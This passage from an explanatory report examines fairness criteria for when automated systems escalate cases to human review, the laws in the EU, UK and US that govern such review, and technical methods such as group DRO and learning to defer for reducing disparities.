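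A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of fraudsters and *y* the average score of innocent people. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of frauds, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the fraud rates do. The only exception is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that requiring only approximate equality doesn't help much, and that the result applies to both human decision-makers and software.

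Better prediction eases only part of the conflict. If the model in the example caught 90% of fraud and flagged 0.5% of innocent people, the hit rates would be 79% and 88%, much closer in relative terms than before. But the escalation rates would be 2.3% and 4.1%, which is further apart, because an accurate model flags each group roughly in proportion to its fraud rate. An agency that judged models by equal escalation rates would therefore prefer the less accurate model.

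### Equal escalation rates

Equal escalation rates are appealing mainly because an auditor can check them without knowing who committed fraud. If reviewers are biased, any criterion that relies on their findings will be biased too, but a count of referrals won't be. Equal rates are also a sensible starting point when nobody has good evidence that the groups differ.

The criterion is weak because it doesn't depend on which members of each group are escalated. The agency in the example could meet it by escalating 90 extra members of group A at random, about 88 of whom would be innocent.

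Auditors often use the American "four-fifths rule" instead of requiring strict equality. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. The rule can also give opposite results for the same system, depending on which outcome is compared. In the first section's invented agency, the model referred 10% of group A and 20% of group B, so the ratio of referral rates is 0.5, which fails. But the model paid 90% of group A and 80% of group B automatically, and the ratio of those rates is 0.89, which passes.

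### Equal false escalation

This criterion is the most intuitive of the five because innocent people in one group have done nothing to deserve more suspicion than innocent people in another. The original system in the example satisfies it, but to do so it has to hold the groups to different standards of evidence. Under the bell-curve assumption, the least suspicious person it flags in group A has a 7% chance of being a fraudster, compared with 14% in group B. Someone with a 10% chance would therefore face a review if they were in group A but not if they were in group B.

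*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly, whatever their group. If the agency flagged everyone with at least a 10% chance of fraud, it would flag 3.2% of innocent people in group A and 7.8% in group B. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that, for a calibrated score and many familiar shapes of distribution, the group with the higher base rate has a higher escalation rate and a higher false positive rate at any threshold that splits both groups.

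Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that false positive rates are not in themselves evidence of fairness or unfairness. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers from two class sections, and 80% of the B grades are correct in each. Two of the 20 papers that deserve an A in the first section wrongly get a B, as do four of the 10 in the second. A student whose paper deserves an A therefore has a 10% chance of a wrong grade in the first section and a 40% chance in the second. But the teacher used the same standard for both, so a student wrongly given a B in the second section would have got the same grade in the first.

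The example is persuasive because the teacher reads every paper equally well, but a fraud model may not assess every case equally well. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that a score can be calibrated and still discriminate. A bank could rate applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. Its scores might be right on average for each group, but it would turn away creditworthy people who live in poor areas. An agency with poor data on one group could discriminate in the same way by accident. Innocent members of that group would then have a real complaint, because better data would have cleared them.

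False escalation rates also depend on people the model would never flag. If another 2,400 obviously innocent people from group B made claims, the group's rate would fall from 5% to 4%, even if the agency treated the original 10,000 exactly as before.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, takes a position between these views. It argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about a person, while the balance of false positives and false negatives concerns how we should treat them. An imbalance is a reason to suspect biased data or a tool that is compounding an earlier injustice, but it doesn't prove unfairness. That seems right for escalation, where unequal rates of false escalation are a good reason to demand an explanation, and a real difference in base rates can be part of it.

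### Equal hit rates and the outcome test

Hit rates are equal when referrals are equally likely to be justified in every group. Agencies can calculate hit rates from their own files, which is one reason the measure is popular.

They are also the basis of the *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending. If a bank's loans to minority borrowers are repaid more often than its loans to white borrowers, the bank may be accepting only exceptionally safe minority applicants. For searches and fraud referrals, by contrast, a lower hit rate in one group suggests that officials need less evidence to search or refer its members.

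#### Averages hide the marginal case

A double standard would show up among the least suspicious people officials refer, but a hit rate is an average over everyone they refer. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others have a 75% chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. If police search everyone with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would suggest bias against Black drivers, even though the police applied the same standard to both groups.

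The same thing happens in the benefit example if the agency flags everyone with at least a 10% chance of fraud. The hit rates are then 21% in group A and 24% in group B, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the agency is harsher on group A.

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a stricter version of the test. For referrals, it would indicate discrimination only if a group has both a higher referral rate and a lower hit rate. Group B in the first section's invented agency meets both conditions, as do DWP's claimants aged 55 to 65. In this section's example, group B's referral and hit rates are both higher, so the test is inconclusive.

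Gaebler and Goel compared the stricter test with the standard outcome test on 2.8 million police stops in California. The standard test indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large police agencies, but the stricter test found consistent evidence of discrimination against Black and Hispanic people. The stricter test can't distinguish prejudice from a badly calibrated score, since both can lead to a double standard.

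However, the guarantee behind the stricter test depends on an assumption about the two groups' risks, which Gaebler and Goel expect to hold when officials find it about equally hard to judge members of each group. They found that it held approximately in lending, bail, policing and law school admissions. Simoiu and colleagues give a hypothetical case where it fails. Police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Because police search the first group more often and find contraband less often, the test suggests bias against that group. But the figures are also consistent with police applying a lower bar for searching the second group, if its guilty members are easier to tell from its innocent ones. The assumption could fail in the same way when software reads some groups less well than others, so even the stricter test can only give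 reason to investigate, rather than prove bias.

#### The finding may be biased

The outcome test also assumes that reviewers' findings are correct. Suppose 20% of the people referred from group A have committed fraud, compared with 10% from group B, because the agency refers group B on weaker evidence. If reviewers also wrongly confirm fraud in one in nine of the innocent people referred from group B, that group's recorded hit rate rises to 20%. The equal rates then hide both biases against group B. Hit rates alone can't reveal this, which is why the gap in hit rates among Dutch students couldn't establish whether the selection was fair.

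### Equal error after review

Most people care more about whether the final decision is right than about who made it. If *s* is a group's escalation rate, *m* the error rate of its automatic decisions and *h* now the error rate of its reviewers, then

final error rate = (1 − s) × m + s × h

Only this criterion counts both the software's confident errors, which no reviewer sees, and the mistakes reviewers make. Because it covers both, it is also harder to satisfy by moving cases between software and staff.

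Equal error rates across groups are the hardest criterion to measure, because the agency has to check samples of both automatic and reviewed decisions against a reliable standard. The agency should count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. If one group has ten wrongful refusals and another of the same size has ten undeserved payments, their error rates match, but only the first group has a grievance. The criterion also doesn't cover waiting time, so a system could meet it even if one group waited a day for the right answer and another waited a month.

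Engineers can build the criterion into the model. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Madras and colleagues, that learns when to defer while also penalising unequal false positives and false negatives. A drawback is that the method needs each person's group membership as an input when it makes a decision. Most such methods also assume that reviewers are equally accurate whatever cases the model sends them. Pesenti and colleagues argue from their galaxy experiment that this assumption is unsafe, so an operator who changes a threshold has to measure the reviewers' errors again.

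### Equal expected burden

This criterion measures what people lose through escalation. If reviews take one day in group A and three in group B, the original system in the example delays innocent people by an average of 0.05 days in group A and 0.15 days in group B, even though its false escalation rates are equal.

Agencies tend to count their own costs rather than the burden on the people they review. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studied American tax audits using about 72,000 randomly selected returns. Misreporting became more common as income rose, but in some years the IRS audited people with fairly low incomes more often than those with higher incomes. Postal audits of poorer taxpayers are cheap for the IRS, so when the researchers simulated audits that maximised the return on the agency's spending, nearly all fell on people with lower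 incomes. The calculation left out the taxpayer's time and stress, and the harm to someone relying on a refund to pay the rent.

Long's argument against equal false positive rates supports counting these costs. Long accepts that different thresholds can be fair if mistakes hurt one group more. Suppose a correct referral is worth £180 and a needless one does £20 of harm. A referral is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud exceeds

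20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

If a needless review does £45 of harm to members of another group, their threshold should be 45 / (45 + 180), or 20%.

The drawback is that someone has to decide how heavily to weigh anxiety and suspicion, and people will disagree. An agency could also equalise the burden by making the better-treated group wait longer, which helps nobody. Changing the threshold is often the wrong fix. The agency in the example would have to cut group B's false escalation rate from 5% to 1.7% to offset the three-day reviews, and it would then catch only about 126 of the group's 400 frauds instead of 200. If it cut the review to one day instead, it would equalise the burden without missing any more fraud.

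### When more escalation is fair

There is a good argument for deliberately sending more of a group's cases to human review if the system makes more mistakes about that group. *Knowing When to Defer* used a version of this argument to defend its higher deferral rates for older students. Escalation can also make it possible to meet fairness criteria. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites research showing that a model required to decide every case can't always satisfy criteria such as equal error rates.

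Jones and colleagues describe an extreme version called the "Robin Hood" reference. It makes as many right and wrong automatic decisions as the real system, but it takes the right ones from the worst-served group first and the wrong ones from the best-served group first. This quickly raises the worst-served group's accuracy and leaves the best-served group worse off. Nobody could build such a system, since it would need to know the right answers in advance, and the real classifiers they tested fell far short of it.

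The argument also depends on review being accurate, quick and free of suspicion. The table shows what happens to two groups of 1,000 housing grant applicants when the software is wrong about group B twice as often as about group A.

| | Group A | Group B, good review | Group B, bad review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software's errors without review | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Cases escalated | 100 | 300 | 300 |
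| Software's errors among those cases | 30 | 105 | 105 |
| Reviewers' error rate | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Errors left after review | 35 | 30 | 135 |
| Wait for a review | 1 day | 1 day | 20 days |

With good review, the group with three times as many escalations gets fewer wrong decisions than group A. Cutting its escalation rate to 10% to make the rates equal would leave it worse off. With bad review, the same group gets more wrong decisions than if the software had decided every case, and its members wait an average of six days, compared with 0.1 days for group A.

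Review makes a group's decisions more accurate only if reviewers make fewer mistakes than the software would have made on the same cases. The software would have been wrong on 35% of the cases it escalated from group B, so reviewers with a 40% error rate made the group's decisions less accurate.

Whether reviewers can do better than the model depends partly on what they can find out. In an identity check, a reviewer can settle the question by asking for another document. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a loan officer judging whether someone will repay has no better access to the future than the model does. The officer may know something useful about the applicant, but more escalation doesn't guarantee that. Sargeant and colleagues also warn that there is often no good reason to assume unaided human judgement is better in uncertain cases.

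Speed matters even if every decision is right, because an applicant may lose a flat while waiting. Suspicion can also affect the decision, as the earlier face-matching experiment suggests, and a note on file may make the next official more doubtful. An agency that defends unequal escalation as help should be able to show that the people it escalates get better decisions and that the review leaves nothing on file that counts against them.

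### Matching the criterion to the trigger

For deferral, the best criterion is equal error rates after review, with a limit on how much longer one group waits. Software defers the cases it can't decide reliably, and some groups have more of these than others. Equal escalation rates would be a poor target because they would keep some of the hardest cases from reaching reviewers. An identity check that treats an uncertain match as suspected fraud should have to meet the standard for risk referral, because it flags the person as a risk as well as requesting review.

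For risk referral, the agency should aim to place the same expected burden on innocent people in each group. If reviews are equally burdensome for everyone, that means equal rates of false escalation. Innocent claimants gain nothing from a fraud check and go through it for everyone else's benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel would object that this may require different standards of evidence for people with equal risks. That objection is strong if the agency knows from random checks that fraud rates differ and that its model works equally well for both groups. Few agencies can show either, so the agency should have to justify the disparity. Even if it can, it should make reviews faster and easier for the group that faces more of them. Referral rates and hit rates are useful early warnings because agencies already have them, but neither should be the target.

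For appeals, the right figure is the share of all legitimate cases, including those never appealed, that end with a wrong decision. Equal numbers of appeals can hide a large disparity, as in the earlier moderation example. Equal success rates can too, because a group whose members appeal only when certain to win may have many more wrongful removals that nobody challenges.

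## What the law requires of human review

Few laws require any of these figures to match across groups. Most only give people a right to a human reviewer. Discrimination law is the main exception, because it can treat review itself as a disadvantage when a rule sends members of one protected group to review more often without good reason.

### Article 22 and the right to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

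The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2023. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court held that the score could itself be a decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody could give the applicant a proper explanation, since SCHUFA would not have to provide one and the bank would lack the information to do so. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which organisations must follow even if nobody invokes it.

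Putting a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't avoid Article 22 if that person nearly always follows the score. The Court also interpreted "decision" broadly, so an automated referral that freezes someone's benefit for weeks could arguably count as one, whatever the caseworker later concludes. The right to human intervention would add little for someone already waiting for a caseworker, but the rights to an explanation and to contest the referral could be valuable. The case concerned a refused loan, so it isn't settled whether the ruling covers referrals.

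The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a later ruling on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of their data the credit agency used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may help to say how different data would have changed the result. A student might learn, for example, that living further from their parents would have kept them off the high-risk list. If the organisation claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

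The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft of the member states' compromise dropped the proposal. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article remained in force.

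### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to over-trust them, and override or stop them. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

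| Use | Listed as high-risk in Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Deciding eligibility for essential public benefits | Yes |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting cheating in exams | Yes |
| Checking that a selfie matches an identity document | No |
| Moderating social media posts | No |

The rules generally do not apply to systems already in use before the start date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An agency that introduced a benefits model in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years before these duties applied. The Act may never cover some simple scoring formulas, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

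The 2026 regulation also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

Article 14 could improve the quality of human review, but it doesn't limit how often a system sends each group to review. The Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems to look for and correct bias in their data. This duty is more relevant to unequal escalation, but it has the same delayed start.

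### Complaints about online platforms

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is the main protection for social media users. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must give users at least six months to complain about removals and suspensions. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not rely on automation alone to make those decisions.

The Act does not specify how closely a person must look at each post. If a platform let software draft every answer and had staff approve them in batches, it would be more likely to satisfy the rule's wording than its purpose.

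Platforms must handle complaints without discrimination, so one that gave some groups less human review might breach the Act. But major platforms don't publish the figures that would show this (see the section on appeals).

### The indirect discrimination test

Discrimination law is the most direct way to challenge unequal escalation. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, *direct* discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Indirect* discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage and that the organisation can't justify.

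Sargeant and colleagues apply the test to a lender whose software withholds its prediction from the loan officer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination because uncertainty depends on data quality, model fit and conflicts between the inputs, so it is too loosely connected to ethnicity or sex. Some legal scholars think a close enough proxy could make an algorithm directly discriminatory, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this would extend to uncertainty.

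Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups. The software withholds its prediction for 100 applicants in group A and 250 in group B, and each of these applicants waits four extra days. A court would ask four questions about indirect discrimination.

1. **Is there a neutral rule?** The threshold is one, because it is the same for every applicant.
2. **Does it put a group at a particular disadvantage?** Members of group B are two and a half times as likely to face the delay, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Their case is stronger if the lender could have corrected the model's poor calibration.
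3. **Does the lender have a legitimate aim?** Reducing wrong decisions in uncertain cases would qualify.
4. **Is the rule a proportionate way to achieve it?** The rule has to serve the aim, and the lender has to consider less discriminatory alternatives.

The last question is the hardest for the lender. If officers wrongly refuse 20 of the 250 applicants from group B but would have wrongly refused 30 without the threshold, the rule serves its aim. But if recalibrating the model would leave only 120 uncertain cases without adding wrong refusals, the lender would struggle to justify delaying the other 130 people. Sargeant and colleagues argue that the lender would have to show that withholding predictions is necessary, not just useful.

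EU law uses a similar test, under which rules can indirectly discriminate against women without mentioning sex. Holstege and colleagues cite a ruling that Spanish pension rules did so by disadvantaging part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women.

One possible defence is that human review is no disadvantage, since data protection law treats it as a safeguard. This defence is stronger if review is quick and accurate, but a court could still treat delay and inconsistency as disadvantages. Sargeant and colleagues believe theirs is the first detailed analysis of such thresholds under British law, so their conclusions are largely untested.

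### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

Sargeant and colleagues argue that the lender would find it easier to justify flagging an uncertain prediction than withholding it. The officer would see a prediction for every applicant, with a yellow warning if the model was unsure. All applicants would go through the same process, and the officer would keep information that might help in a borderline case. A lender that withheld predictions would also have a weaker case because it could have flagged them instead.

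Flagging could still harm the group that gets more warnings. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant will repay but marks the prediction as uncertain. An officer who is prejudiced, or who treats any warning as a bad sign, may refuse a loan the model would have approved. If this happened more often to one ethnic group, the lender might have to justify the flag under the same test.

Sargeant and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether flags lead to better decisions, and they call for research on whether officers override flagged predictions more often for some groups. They are also pessimistic about overrides in lending, but their main evidence is the study of American bail judges described earlier, which they mistakenly present as a study of lenders.

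Some evidence also favours withholding. In the earlier experiment with wildlife photos, people were more accurate when they couldn't see the model's prediction. If loan officers behaved the same way, a lender could argue that flagging would achieve its aim less well than withholding. The legal advantage of flagging therefore depends partly on an experiment that no one has yet run with real loan officers.

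### The Dutch student grant checks

In November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority published its finding that the rule DUO used to choose which student grant recipients to check was itself discriminatory. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the authority found that DUO had based its risk factors on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification for them. DUO had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

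The authority held that this breached Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and fairly. Treating vocational students as riskier than university students without good reason was enough for a breach, so the authority didn't need to establish that more students with a migration background were wrongly accused. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) quotes the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that such distinctions are "just as much discrimination" as those based on origin.

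The education minister separately concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European background. The facts fit the four-part test. DUO's factors appeared neutral but put these students at a disadvantage, and preventing misuse of grants was a legitimate aim. But DUO had never evaluated whether the algorithm worked, so it could not show that the disadvantage was necessary. It could also have chosen students at random, as it did from 2023.

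The minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced the compensation and reversals described earlier. The home visits did not make the system lawful, and they were part of the harm because the formula helped decide who had to undergo them.

### Britain's equality duty and new rules on automation

The public sector equality duty also requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, even if no one has proved discrimination. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues say that the duty applies when a body buys software and continues for as long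 as the body uses it. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

This could be a problem for DWP, which has not measured whether its advances model refers some ethnic groups more often. DWP can point to its published analysis by age and its reason for rejecting incomplete survey data, but a court might still ask why it hadn't found another way to check. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that claimants could also bring discrimination claims over how DWP profiles people for review. It adds that the Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for them.

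Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Sargeant and colleagues explain that, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make significant decisions by software alone unless the decisions use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Those safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can define what that means. An organisation could therefore try to avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer who approves almost everything. A reviewer who makes biased decisions would also increase the risk of a discrimination claim. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording how uncertain the model was, whether the reviewer agreed with it, and why. These records would help show whether the review was real,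 and a court could use them to compare how reviewers treated different groups.

### Enforcement and human review in the United States

*Disparate impact* in American law is similar to indirect discrimination. In employment, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it. Congress wrote this rule into civil rights law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can also bring disparate impact claims in housing.

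Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations it funds. People can still sue over disparate impact in employment and housing, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. But since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, they have not been able to sue under the disparate impact rules for federally funded programmes. Someone whom a state benefits system sends to human review too often would therefore depend much more on the government to act.

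In the same month as Trump's order, the White House issued a memo, M-25-21, on federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires extra safeguards when AI is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train the staff who oversee them, and offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced had also required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination as a separate step.

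Some states go further. In California, only a licensed clinician, not software, may deny insured care as medically unnecessary. From 1 January 2027, the state will also require many businesses that replace human judgement with software in areas such as lending, housing and employment to let people opt out. In many cases, a business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. These rules protect people from too little human review, but they don't address systems that send one group to review too often.

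Courts have also tried to protect people by warning the human decision-maker. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing if they also exercised their own judgement. It required five written warnings with each report, including one about studies that had questioned how the software classified minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges can do little to evaluate the software and the score may anchor their decision.

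### Limits on collecting ethnicity data

An organisation often can't check for indirect discrimination without knowing people's ethnicity, but privacy law restricts this information because others could misuse it. The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This prohibition doesn't cover age or sex, so comparisons by either are easier.

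The 2026 changes to the AI Act widened the exception that allows the use of sensitive data for bias checks. Developers of high-risk systems may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not work. They must secure the data, restrict access, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI systems, can now do the same for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

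This exception already applies, although the main high-risk duties don't yet. The EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" condition, according to the National Law Review, and the final text kept it. But under the exception, organisations that only use a system have no duty to check it for bias. An agency that doesn't want to know whether it refers one ethnic group too often can choose not to use the exception.

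The requirement to try other data first may favour the method behind the Dutch audit, which used group totals instead of each student's ethnicity.

British law has a separate exception for monitoring equality of opportunity. It lets organisations use ethnicity data to compare how they treat different groups, but not to make decisions about particular people. American lenders face tighter limits. They collect race data for most mortgages but generally can't ask about race for other consumer loans, so auditors often have to estimate it.

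### Different thresholds for different groups

Sargeant and colleagues list less discriminatory alternatives to withholding predictions, including a separate threshold for each group. But a threshold based on ethnicity could itself be direct discrimination. Suppose a benefits agency refers members of one ethnic group at a fraud score of 10% and members of another at 15%. A claimant from the first group with a score of 12% could say that the agency referred them because of their ethnicity. Under British law, the agency generally couldn't defend this by showing that it meant to make the system fairer.

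The Equality Act makes some exceptions. An organisation can justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so DWP would have a better chance of defending a separate threshold for older claimants. The Act also allows more favourable treatment of disabled people. It permits proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage suffered by other protected groups, but an agency that relied on this to set thresholds by ethnicity would be taking a legal risk.

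Data protection law is another obstacle to using a group threshold, because the agency would need to know the group of every new claimant. British law's monitoring exception doesn't allow this, and the EU exception for bias correction probably doesn't suit a system that would need ethnicity data indefinitely. Article 22 also restricts the use of such data in solely automated decisions.

American law is stricter in some areas. Since 1991, it has banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Government agencies that treat people differently by race must meet the most demanding constitutional standard.

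An organisation has more freedom if it sets thresholds by photo quality, document type or another factor that isn't a protected characteristic. It may then be able to reduce a disparity without recording anyone's ethnicity. It would still have to check the effect on each group, because a neutral threshold can fail the indirect discrimination test.

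## How to reduce unequal escalation

A threshold based on photo quality can fix only a disparity that comes from bad photos. Other causes need repairs elsewhere, such as in the model's training, the rule that triggers a review, or the review itself. Repairs made earlier in this process leave fewer people waiting for a reviewer, but they also tend to need more data about groups.

### Repairing the model

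If a model has too few examples of a group, the obvious remedy is to collect more. In the earlier lending example, the estimate of the group's repayment rate was based on ten borrowers and had a standard error of 12.6 percentage points. A hundred borrowers would reduce it to 4 points and a thousand to 1.3, so the first extra records reduce the error the most. But the lender has to lend to those people before it can learn whether they repay.

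Adding training data can also change which cases reach reviewers. When Pesenti and colleagues removed most examples of one category of post from a hate-speech training set, that category's share of the deferred posts rose from about half to about 90% under all three deferral methods they tested. Adding examples of a rare kind of case should therefore make the review queue more balanced. The study's volunteers made fewer mistakes when the queue was balanced.

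Another option is to change what training rewards. Instead of the average loss over all cases, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises

the largest average loss in any group

Suppose 90% of training cases come from group A and 10% from group B. The first model has an average loss of 0.20 on group A and 0.80 on group B, and the second has 0.28 and 0.35. Their overall average losses are 0.26 and 0.29, so ordinary training would favour the first model. Group DRO would favour the second because its worst group loss is 0.35, compared with 0.80 for the first.

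Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group DRO on the five datasets where abstention had widened the gaps between groups. Accuracy became much more even across groups, and raising the confidence threshold now consistently made the automatic answers for the worst group more accurate, at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO is designed only to equalize losses, but it also made the worst group's margins much more similar to those of the other groups, so confident errors were no longer concentrated in that group.

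Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, though not for new cases. It can also reduce accuracy. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* reports that group DRO beat ordinary training on skin images but did worse on mammograms. On a 100-point measure of accuracy across different levels of clinician involvement, it scored 84.4 on the mammograms, compared with 88.3 for ordinary training. It also scored lower on a version of the measure that penalises gaps between age groups, at 80.5 against 84.2, so the loss of accuracy did not improve fairness by that measure.

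Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities separately for each group without changing the model. In the first section's invented agency, a fraud score of one in three corresponded to an actual fraud rate of 40% in group A and 20% in group B. If the agency replaced the scores with those rates and kept its 30% threshold, it would refer nobody from group B. That would spare 32 genuine claimants a review, but the agency would pay eight more fraudulent requests. Real scores vary more than in this example, so some of group B's requests would stay above the threshold.

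Recalibration also requires the agency to know each claimant's group when making the decision, and it doesn't help if the model ranks cases badly, as Grimbly found with African languages.

### Changing what triggers a review

An operator can also set separate thresholds for each group, where the law allows it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives each group two thresholds. The system answers "no" below the lower one and "yes" above the upper one, and it defers everything in between. Two groups need only four thresholds, so the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

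They also proposed *learning to defer*, which takes the reviewer's weaknesses into account. Training minimises

errors of the whole system + γ × number of deferrals + α × unfairness

The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it decides and the reviewer's errors on the rest. Unfairness is the average gap between groups in the false positive and false negative rates of the final decisions. The operator chooses γ, the penalty for each review, and α, the weight on fairness. If reviewers are particularly bad at judging one group, the model learns to decide more of that group's cases itself, even when its predictions are uncertain.

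Madras and colleagues tested a system that defers some cases to a reviewer, using COMPAS data and health records with simulated reviewers. When the reviewer was heavily biased, the system compensated by deferring the two groups at different rates. In another test, they made the reviewer less reliable for younger defendants or male patients by reversing its answers 30% of the time. The system then deferred fewer of those cases, and the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone. Requiring equal escalation rates would have prevented both adjustments.

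The size of the gains means little for real courts, however. The researchers made the simulated reviewer better informed than the model by telling it whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which no judge knows in advance.

#### One algorithm step by step

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derived the most accurate rule that stays within a chosen fairness limit. For example, a lender with applicants from two equally large groups might want their approval rates to differ by no more than five percentage points.

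1. The lender uses past applications to train models that estimate three probabilities for each applicant: that the applicant will repay, that a loan officer's decision would be right, and that the officer would approve the loan.
2. It gives each option a value equal to its chance of being right. For approval, this is the chance that the applicant will repay. For refusal, it is the chance that the applicant won't. For deferral, it is the chance that the officer would be right.
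3. It subtracts a penalty from the value of approving someone in the group with more approvals, and adds the same amount in the other group. Deferral gets only part of this adjustment, in proportion to the chance that the officer would approve.
4. It picks the option with the highest value for each applicant in a set of applications that it kept out of training, and calculates the approval gap.
5. It raises the penalty from zero until the gap is within five points. A larger penalty never widens the gap, so the search is quick. If the gap jumps past the limit at some penalty, the lender chooses randomly between tied options to land on it exactly.

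The table shows the result for an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying. The officer has a 60% chance of being right and a 30% chance of approving, and the penalty is 0.10.

| Option | No fairness limit | Group approved more often | Group approved less often |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Approve | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Send to an officer | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| **Outcome** | Officer | Officer | Approved |

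Two people with identical files are therefore treated differently because of their group, which may be illegal. The lender can't avoid this by making the model and the officers fair separately. Charusaie and Samadi show that a fair model and a fair person can still form an unfair system when they divide the cases between them.

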